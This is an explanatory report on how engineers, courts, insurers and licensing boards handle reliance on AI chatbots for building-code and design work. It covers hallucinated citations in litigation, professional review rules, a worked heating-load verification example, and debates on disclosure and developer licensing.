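Engineers carry professional liability insurance for mistakes in their services, while contractors carry general liability insurance for injuries and property damage. The clearest new wording on AI is in general liability, where Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, issued several exclusions for generative AI with a January 2026 edition date. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* lists one as form CG 40 47. The form's definition of generative AI covers any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code.

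The exclusion is optional and applies to loss "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). A claim against the Vancouver engineer would normally go to the engineer's professional liability policy, which the exclusion does not affect. The contractor may face a greater risk, because American courts often read "arising out of" broadly. Its insurer could argue that the cracked beams arose out of the engineer's chatbot answer, even if the contractor had never used AI. No court appears to have tested that argument.

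It is not yet clear how many policies contain such exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) reported that more insurers were filing to use them, but that their use might not be known until customers renewed. A specialist it quoted expected insurers to adopt some version rapidly in most types of coverage, which could include engineers' professional policies. *Most A&E liability insurers plan rate hikes in 2026* (Araullo, 2026) reports that 73% of the 15 leading American insurers of architects and engineers surveyed by the broker Ames & Gough planned modest rate increases for 2026. The insurers mentioned AI among their reasons, along with rising claim costs and economic uncertainty, but the survey doesn't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

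Older standard contracts cover AI only through their general wording. The 2017 edition of the American Institute of Architects' owner-architect agreement, form B101, predates ChatGPT. It requires the skill and care that architects ordinarily provide in the same or a similar place and circumstances. An architect who relies on an unchecked chatbot answer can breach that clause even though it doesn't mention AI.

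A clause requiring the engineer to check every AI-supplied code value against the adopted edition would be more useful to an owner than a promise that all AI output in the design is correct, since the engineer can actually do the checking. Professional liability policies commonly exclude promises that go beyond the ordinary standard of care. Under such a policy, an engineer who broke the promise would owe money that the insurer would not pay, and the owner might never collect it.

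In 2024, Kassabian and Lim saw no general need for firms to tell clients about AI use, except for generated or altered images, audio and video. One of their reasons was that firms would struggle to identify accurately where and how much they had used AI. That may be true, but an engineer who can't reconstruct how AI shaped a design will also struggle to defend the design in court.

### What happens to experts who use AI

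If the Vancouver owner sues, each side will probably hire an engineer to testify about the roof. *LeDoux v. Outliers*, a recent case in the federal court in Tacoma, shows how an expert's use of AI can decide the outcome. The plaintiff, a nurse, claimed that the Army court-martialed her after she took tainted supplements, according to Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026).

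In July 2026 a court fined a lawyer $3,000 for filings with dozens of inaccurate citations. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports that the lawyer blamed her unfamiliarity with two well-known AI tools. The judge called her "blind trust" in them unfounded. She also had to certify in every later filing that she had checked each citation herself.

On August 18, the court excluded an expert's report because its invented citations to academic articles made his opinions unreliable. The lawyer had conceded a role in preparing the expert reports, and the experts apparently had not checked the citations, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations*. Without the report, the plaintiff did not have enough evidence for a trial, so the court permanently dismissed her claims. An owner whose roof really is too weak could lose a case the same way if an expert's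 report cites invented articles.

Judges have been more lenient with smaller errors. In a California copyright case against Anthropic, the maker of Claude, an expert used Claude to format her citations, and it got one wrong. Willkie explains that the federal court struck out only the paragraph containing that citation because it linked to a real article. In 2024, a New York court was more troubled by an expert who had checked his damages calculations with Microsoft's Copilot but could not recall his prompt or explain how Copilot worked. The court entered the same prompt into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time. An engineer who had checked a beam with a chatbot could expect similar questions.

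Experts may also have to hand over their prompts. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, an environmental group is suing Shell companies in Connecticut federal court over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find relevant documents. An assistant ran the search with GPT-4o. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, a magistrate judge treated the prompts as part of her method and ordered the group to disclose those she or her team had used in producing her report. If the group found nothing more after a diligent search, it had to say so in a signed response. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable* (2026) quotes the judge's warning that the group could face sanctions if that was untrue.

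The court suspended the order while the group objected, and District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld it in November 2026. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that he added another ground: prompts that determine which documents an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinions, which federal rules already require her report to disclose. The group has until December 18 to comply. It had told Shell that nobody stored the experimental prompts, so it may be unable to produce a full set.

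The ruling does not bind other courts, and it covers experts who testify, not engineers doing ordinary design work. But in most American lawsuits, the other side can request a designer's relevant chats as ordinary evidence. Saved chats would hurt the Vancouver engineer, who asked one question about snow and did not follow up, but would help an engineer who had asked about the wall, found the drift rule and noted the section number.

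English courts are also moving toward openness about AI use. In November 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported the instruction, which followed a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure.

### Discipline

Courts have punished many lawyers for relying on AI, but no engineering licensing board appears to have published an order disciplining an engineer for it. This does not show that engineers are more careful, since a snow load left out of a design can go unnoticed for much longer than a false citation in court. Boards also depend heavily on complaints, and an owner who complains about cracked beams may never learn that the engineer used a chatbot.

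Even without a rule about AI, a board could discipline the Vancouver engineer for negligence, or for sealing work without responsible charge if the engineer had let the chatbot make the design decisions. As with permit corrections, the chatbot might not appear in the published order.

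## What do professional rules require of human review, and is it enough?

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, examined the case of an American engineer who used AI for two tasks on the same job. The engineer checked one result closely and the other hastily, and missed safety features that local regulations required. The board approved of much of the first use and condemned the second. Licensing boards now ask for similar care, but they say little about how to check an AI's answer, and their rules don't apply to homeowners or others without a license.

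### One engineer, two ways of checking

The engineer, identified in the case only as Engineer A, was licensed and had several years of environmental experience. A client wanted a report on a chemical of growing concern, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site the engineer had monitored for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure there. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had retired, so the engineer turned to AI.

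For the report, the engineer gave the client's information to an AI program, refined the draft with a few more prompts, and checked key facts against journal articles. The engineer also searched the web for the draft's wording to see whether the AI had copied it. For the design, the engineer used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool that was new to the market. After a "cursory review" and some adjustments for the site, the engineer sent the client the plans. The engineer did not mention AI in either document.

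The client was satisfied with the report, though it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features that local regulations required. The case doesn't identify the features or the regulations, so we can't tell why the tool left the features out. The client happened to read the plans closely enough to notice the problems, which a homeowner probably would not have done.

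The ethics board found that the engineer had checked the report thoroughly enough to keep it under the engineer's direction and control. But it faulted the engineer for giving the AI private client information without permission and for not citing the report's technical sources.

The ethics board's reasoning on privacy is weak. Because the AI program was open-source, the board treated entering the client's information as roughly equivalent to publishing it. But open-source means anyone can read the program's code, not the data people enter. If the engineer ran the program on an office computer, the information may never have left the building. The board's objection is much stronger if the engineer typed the information into a public website.

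On the design, the ethics board objected that the engineer had sealed the plans without keeping responsible charge of them. It did not object to the drafting tool itself. The engineer should have treated the tool like an intern by setting the constraints, challenging its recommendations, and accepting the result only after understanding it.

The ethics board had taken the same approach to older technology. It had allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design software if they had prepared the drawings or directed the people who did. In another case, an advertisement promised that a CD-ROM would let engineers design a highway by clicking on "Highways", even if they had never designed one. The board ruled that an engineer with no experience designing facilities could not ethically offer that service by relying on the disc.

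### Which rules bind

In the United States, state licensing boards, not NSPE, have the power to suspend a license. Their national council, NCEES, adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. The statement is not binding by itself, and it urges each board to write its own guidelines or rules. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to engineers and surveyors with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The letter says that Idaho has not adopted the statement into law or rule. The board thought it prudent to share the statement because engineers and surveyors across the country were increasingly using AI to generate plans and technical analyses.

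The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors decided that AI required no new rules. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as another software tool and applies the state's existing rules to it. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, takes a similar position in its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025).

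North Carolina is stricter. The state licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Although these are guidelines, they interpret the state's conduct rules, and Eben explains in *Law* that those rules bind everyone who holds a North Carolina license.

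PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) warns engineers and geoscientists in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, that not following PEGNL's guidelines could lead to discipline.

The most detailed rules come from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body in London whose members value property, inspect buildings and manage construction costs. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has bound all members and regulated firms worldwide since March 9, 2026 (RICS, 2026).

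| Source of the rules | Do they bind? | Checking | Records | Telling clients | Client data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCEES Position Statement 6.10 | No, unless a board adopts it | Independent checks before use | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Not mentioned | Protect privacy and security |
| Texas | The advice applies binding rules | Review for completeness and accuracy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Keep it confidential |
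| North Carolina | The guidelines interpret binding rules | Be able to reproduce the result without AI | Inputs, outputs, methods and validation | Not mentioned | Manage it securely |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Ignoring them could lead to discipline | Verify outputs independently | Tool version, AI's role, sources and checks | When AI materially affects the work | Manage privacy and security risks |
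| RICS | Yes | Written decision on reliability, or random samples for high-volume work | Reliability decisions, tools used and risks | In writing, before using AI | Get written consent before uploading private data |

All five require competence. Texas and North Carolina tell engineers not to use AI on a project they aren't already competent to do, and NCEES has the same principle. An engineer who has never designed a heating system therefore can't use a chatbot to make up for that inexperience. PEGNL also expects engineers to learn a tool's limits before using it, and RICS requires a basic understanding of how AI systems work and fail.

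PEGNL comes closest to addressing outdated codes. It requires engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers and, if the tool retrieves information from a collection of documents, to record those sources and assess their quality. An engineer who checked a code assistant's sources this way should notice if it held the wrong edition.

However, PEGNL also lets engineers verify outputs with "traditional methods or professional judgment". An engineer could read an answer, find it plausible and call that professional judgment, but this kind of checking by eye didn't work for Jeff Hancock. The guideline's minimum steps for verifying a tool also include compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI across an organization. Compliance seems a lot to ask of an engineer who works alone.

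RICS asks for more specific evidence of judgment. A surveyor must write down any assumptions behind an AI output, the main concerns about its reliability, what could reduce those concerns, and whether the output is fit for purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for using it. The requirement applies only to outputs that materially affect the service, such as a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault.

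American rules may not become that specific soon. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) contains 13 proposals from the committee that maintains the council's model law and rules, and none deals with AI.

These rules also don't cover many of the people who ask chatbots about codes. A contractor who builds a house from the code's prescriptive tables may never hire an engineer, and a homeowner has no professional license at stake. On their projects, the plan reviewer may be the first person with a professional duty to notice a chatbot's mistake.

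### Checking one calculation

None of the five sets of rules gives steps for checking an answer about a building code, but their common requirements can be turned into a procedure.

Suppose a mechanical engineer is designing the heating for a house in Scottsdale, where the system must be able to hold 68°F in every habitable room when it is 34°F outside. The house loses 600 Btu of heat per hour for each degree of difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. (A Btu is about enough heat to warm a pound of water by 1°F.) A chatbot multiplies 600 by the 34-degree difference, gets 20,400 Btu per hour, and approves a heat pump rated at 24,000 Btu per hour.

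Before relying on the chatbot's answer, the engineer writes down which code applies. Scottsdale's 2022 amendments adopt the 2021 residential code, and the engineer confirms with the city that this edition will still be in force when the owner applies for the permit. The engineer also checks that the chatbot used Scottsdale's outdoor temperature, since the mountains of northern Arizona get much colder.

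The engineer then opens the heating rule and every other section the chatbot cited. The rule applies to each habitable room, but the chatbot checked only the house as a whole. Repeating the multiplication would not have exposed this error, because the arithmetic was correct.

Next, the engineer recalculates from the drawings and the manufacturer's data, without reusing the chatbot's figures. Heat pumps usually deliver less heat as the outside air gets colder, and this one's 24,000 rating applies at 47°F. The manufacturer's table lists only 19,800 at 34°F, so the heat pump is too small even for the whole house.

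The engineer chooses a larger model that delivers 24,000 Btu per hour at 34°F and checks each room. A corner bedroom with large windows loses 90 Btu per hour per degree, so it needs 3,060 Btu per hour. The ducts send it only a tenth of the output, or 2,400. At 34°F outside, that bedroom would reach only about 61°F at night, even with the heat pump running constantly. The engineer enlarges its duct and recalculates.

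The engineer also has to look for exceptions and amendments the chatbot left out. For example, a chatbot might suggest a portable heater for the cold bedroom, but portable heaters do not count toward compliance under the model code. Searching the city's amendments for every mention of heating takes a few minutes and may reveal a local change.

Finally, the engineer records the edition, the sections read, the chatbot's version and answer, the separate calculation, and the two errors. A page is probably enough. The engineer seals the drawings only after they show the larger heat pump and duct, and repeats the calculation if the owner later changes the windows.

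When an error could kill someone, a second engineer should do a separate calculation without seeing the chatbot's answer or the first engineer's. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Work* (2025) reminds engineers in British Columbia that the regulator's requirements for documented checking and independent review still apply when they use AI.

The procedure can still fail if a relevant rule is in a section that the chatbot doesn't mention and the engineer doesn't think to open. Reading the whole chapter helps, as does asking the building department about anything unusual.

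### Can an engineer take charge of reasoning that AI did?

Under the definition NSPE uses, an engineer in responsible charge takes part in the work from conception to completion. Reviewing finished drawings without helping to develop them is not enough. An engineer who asks AI for a complete design and then checks it could fail this test, even if the check is careful. The AI can't legally certify the work because, as Kassabian and Lim point out, it isn't a person.

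One reply is that engineers have always sealed work they did not do themselves. They choose the loads, the method and the acceptable limits, and judge the result, without repeating every step of a junior's calculation or solving by hand the thousands of equations inside a structural analysis program. An engineer who does the same with AI has still made the engineering decisions.

This is mostly right, but AI differs from both juniors and ordinary software. A good junior will say which assumption seemed doubtful. A chatbot can also explain its answer, but the explanation may not match how it produced the answer. Conventional analysis software normally gives the same result for the same input. ChatGPT used a different method in each of three attempts at one of Dowell and Shajihan's structural problems.

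The ethics board seems to have applied the definition loosely to Engineer A's report, which AI drafted and the engineer then reviewed. It may have done so because the engineer had monitored the site for over a year. The client's remark about two authors also suggests that the engineer wrote the data analysis and left mainly the background to AI.

North Carolina's requirement is a better test for most calculations because it depends on what the engineer can do. The engineer in Scottsdale could have designed the heating without a chatbot, so they can judge whether the chatbot's method makes sense.

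But taken literally, it would rule out some safe uses of AI. Suppose an AI compares 10,000 arrangements of beams and proposes the lightest. No engineer could repeat that search by hand, but one could check that the proposed beams are strong enough. PEGNL lists AI optimization of a structural design as appropriate if an engineer manually verifies the result against the codes. North Carolina's board could reasonably accept this too, because the building's safety depends on the chosen beams, not on whether a lighter arrangement exists.

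### Does checking cancel the time saved?

For a single calculation, checking the chatbot's work often cancels out the time it saves. If a heating design takes three hours by hand, and the engineer has to redo nearly all of it to check the chatbot, the chatbot has saved almost no time.

AI saves more time when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A chatbot might take a minute to find an obscure code exception that would take an engineer an hour to find, and the engineer can confirm that it exists by reading one paragraph. But this doesn't rule out other exceptions, so an engineer who needs to know that nothing is missing still has to search.

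Some offices have two engineers calculate important loads separately. Replacing one of them with AI could save time, but the office would lose a human check on the other engineer's calculation.

RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* is more optimistic. It cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy BCG in which many regular AI users reported saving at least a working day a week. RICS adds that surveyors will get such gains only if they use their judgment to frame the task and take responsibility for the result. The survey covered AI users generally, and the reported savings don't account for time others later spend fixing mistakes.

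Under the RICS standard, surveyors doing high-volume work check random samples of outputs rather than every one. If a firm checks 20 of 400 outputs and 5% of the 400 are wrong, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 19%. Even after finding an error, the firm still has to find the others. Sampling may be good enough for summaries of old inspection reports, but it is not good enough for calculating the strength of 400 beams.

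Proper checking therefore takes up much of the time AI saves on the calculations where mistakes matter most. That is a reason to use AI for other work, or as an extra check after an engineer has finished, rather than to check less.

### Who will check when today's engineers retire?

Checking AI advice depends on skills that engineers learn partly by doing routine work. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101*, a report for the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers, Longo, Shannon and colleagues (2026) warn that firms are most likely to give AI the small, repetitive tasks that teach juniors judgment. Future senior engineers could then lack what the report calls "oversight readiness". They would still be legally accountable for everything they sealed, but less able to tell whether it was right.

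The ethics case shows how much can depend on one experienced reviewer. Engineer A had relied on a mentor's reviews, and the trouble began after the mentor retired. Engineer A was already competent, so a junior engineer who had learned mainly by editing AI drafts would presumably have done worse.

Firms could have juniors do the independent recalculation by hand before they see the AI's answer. This would train them and improve the check. But it takes time, and a firm under pressure to lower its fees may not want to pay for training that benefits the junior's next employer. Reviewing the AI's work alone might not teach juniors enough. In Rape's small pilot, engineering students were good at finding errors in AI-written solutions overall, but scored lower when the basic approach was wrong.

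Licensing boards could help by changing what counts as experience. NCEES's model rules already require an applicant's experience to show increasing quality and responsibility. A board could also ask for a few substantial calculations that the applicant did without AI and can explain in an interview. This would take fairly few resources and give firms a reason to keep some routine work for people.

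Longo and colleagues are making a prediction and present no data showing that engineers' skills have declined. Earlier software also took over calculations that juniors used to do by hand, and the profession adapted. But nobody in the office or on site thought the CROSS slab looked odd, which suggests that the profession did not adapt completely.

### Should engineers tell clients about AI?

Before using AI that materially affects their work, RICS members must tell clients in writing when and why they will use it. They must also explain in the contract how a client can object or seek redress, whether the client can opt out, and, if known, how far the firm's insurance covers AI. PEGNL requires disclosure when AI materially influences a document or decision, and wants clients to give informed consent.

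NSPE's ethics board was inconsistent about whether engineers must disclose their use of AI. In its discussion, it argued that AI had "fundamentally shaped" the report and the design, and that this warranted disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work. In its conclusion, it decided that Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to disclose AI use unless the contract required it, as with other software. It then recommended that engineers consider disclosing AI's role when it is significant.

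The conclusion is more convincing than the argument about credit. Engineers owe credit to people whose work they use, and AI is not a person. A better reason for clients to want to know is that AI may affect their privacy, their insurance and the kinds of errors in the work.

Kassabian and Lim objected that firms would struggle to say where they had used AI. This objection has probably become stronger as software companies add AI to ordinary office programs. If every contract says that the firm may use AI, clients will learn nothing from that statement. RICS reduces this problem by limiting disclosure to material uses, although firms will disagree about what is material.

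Disclosing the use of AI also doesn't correct errors by itself. Engineer A's client noticed that safety features were missing without knowing about the AI, and a client who did know might have been no better at reading plans.

Telling the person who checks the work that a chatbot was used may matter more. Longo and colleagues imagine a trainee who asks a chatbot to adapt a standard specification for a project. A senior engineer checks the project-specific sections and approves the document. The chatbot has also altered a standard clause that should never change, and the firm discovers this only after it has caused extra cost. If the senior engineer had known about the chatbot, they could have found every change in a few seconds with a file-comparison program.

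Plan reviewers could use the same information, since a reviewer who knows that a chatbot supplied the design values might look harder at local amendments. PEGNL requires engineers to state in their reports which AI tools they used and how they verified the results, partly so that reviewers can judge the conclusions. If building departments asked for such a statement with each application, permit files would also begin to show how often AI leads to code errors. Applicants might hide their use of AI if they thought disclosing it would delay a permit, so cities would have to use the statement to guide the review and not count it against the design.

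### Should the people who build the tools need a license?

In a separate position statement, NSPE argues that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It says licensing would ensure they were qualified and accountable. It also wants developers to treat upgrades with as much care as the original launch, which would matter to an engineer whose chatbot changes between projects.

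The argument is strongest for software sold specifically to check designs. It seems odd that an engineer must answer for a beam calculation, but nobody with a license has to answer for a program that checks thousands of them. A company could put one licensed engineer in charge of the rules in its code checker, much as a design firm has one engineer seal a project that many people worked on.

It is harder to apply to general chatbots. Their developers may not know that someone will use them to size a beam, and it is unclear whether this use counts as a direct impact on public safety. Hundreds of people may work on one model, and none of them could honestly claim direct control over how it answers every question about building codes.

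A license would also need a suitable exam, because one in structural engineering would not show that someone can evaluate a language model. Under NCEES's policies, a new professional exam requires an accredited degree program in the subject, the support of a national professional or technical society, and letters from at least ten licensing boards that can show a need for it. AI developers could easily release several generations of models before that process is complete.

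NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would benefit from wider licensing, and its statement offers no evidence that licensed developers make fewer errors. A more direct approach would be to require sellers of code-checking software to publish how many known violations it misses for each adopted code edition they say it covers. Engineers and cities could then compare products before buying them, whether or not the developers had licenses.
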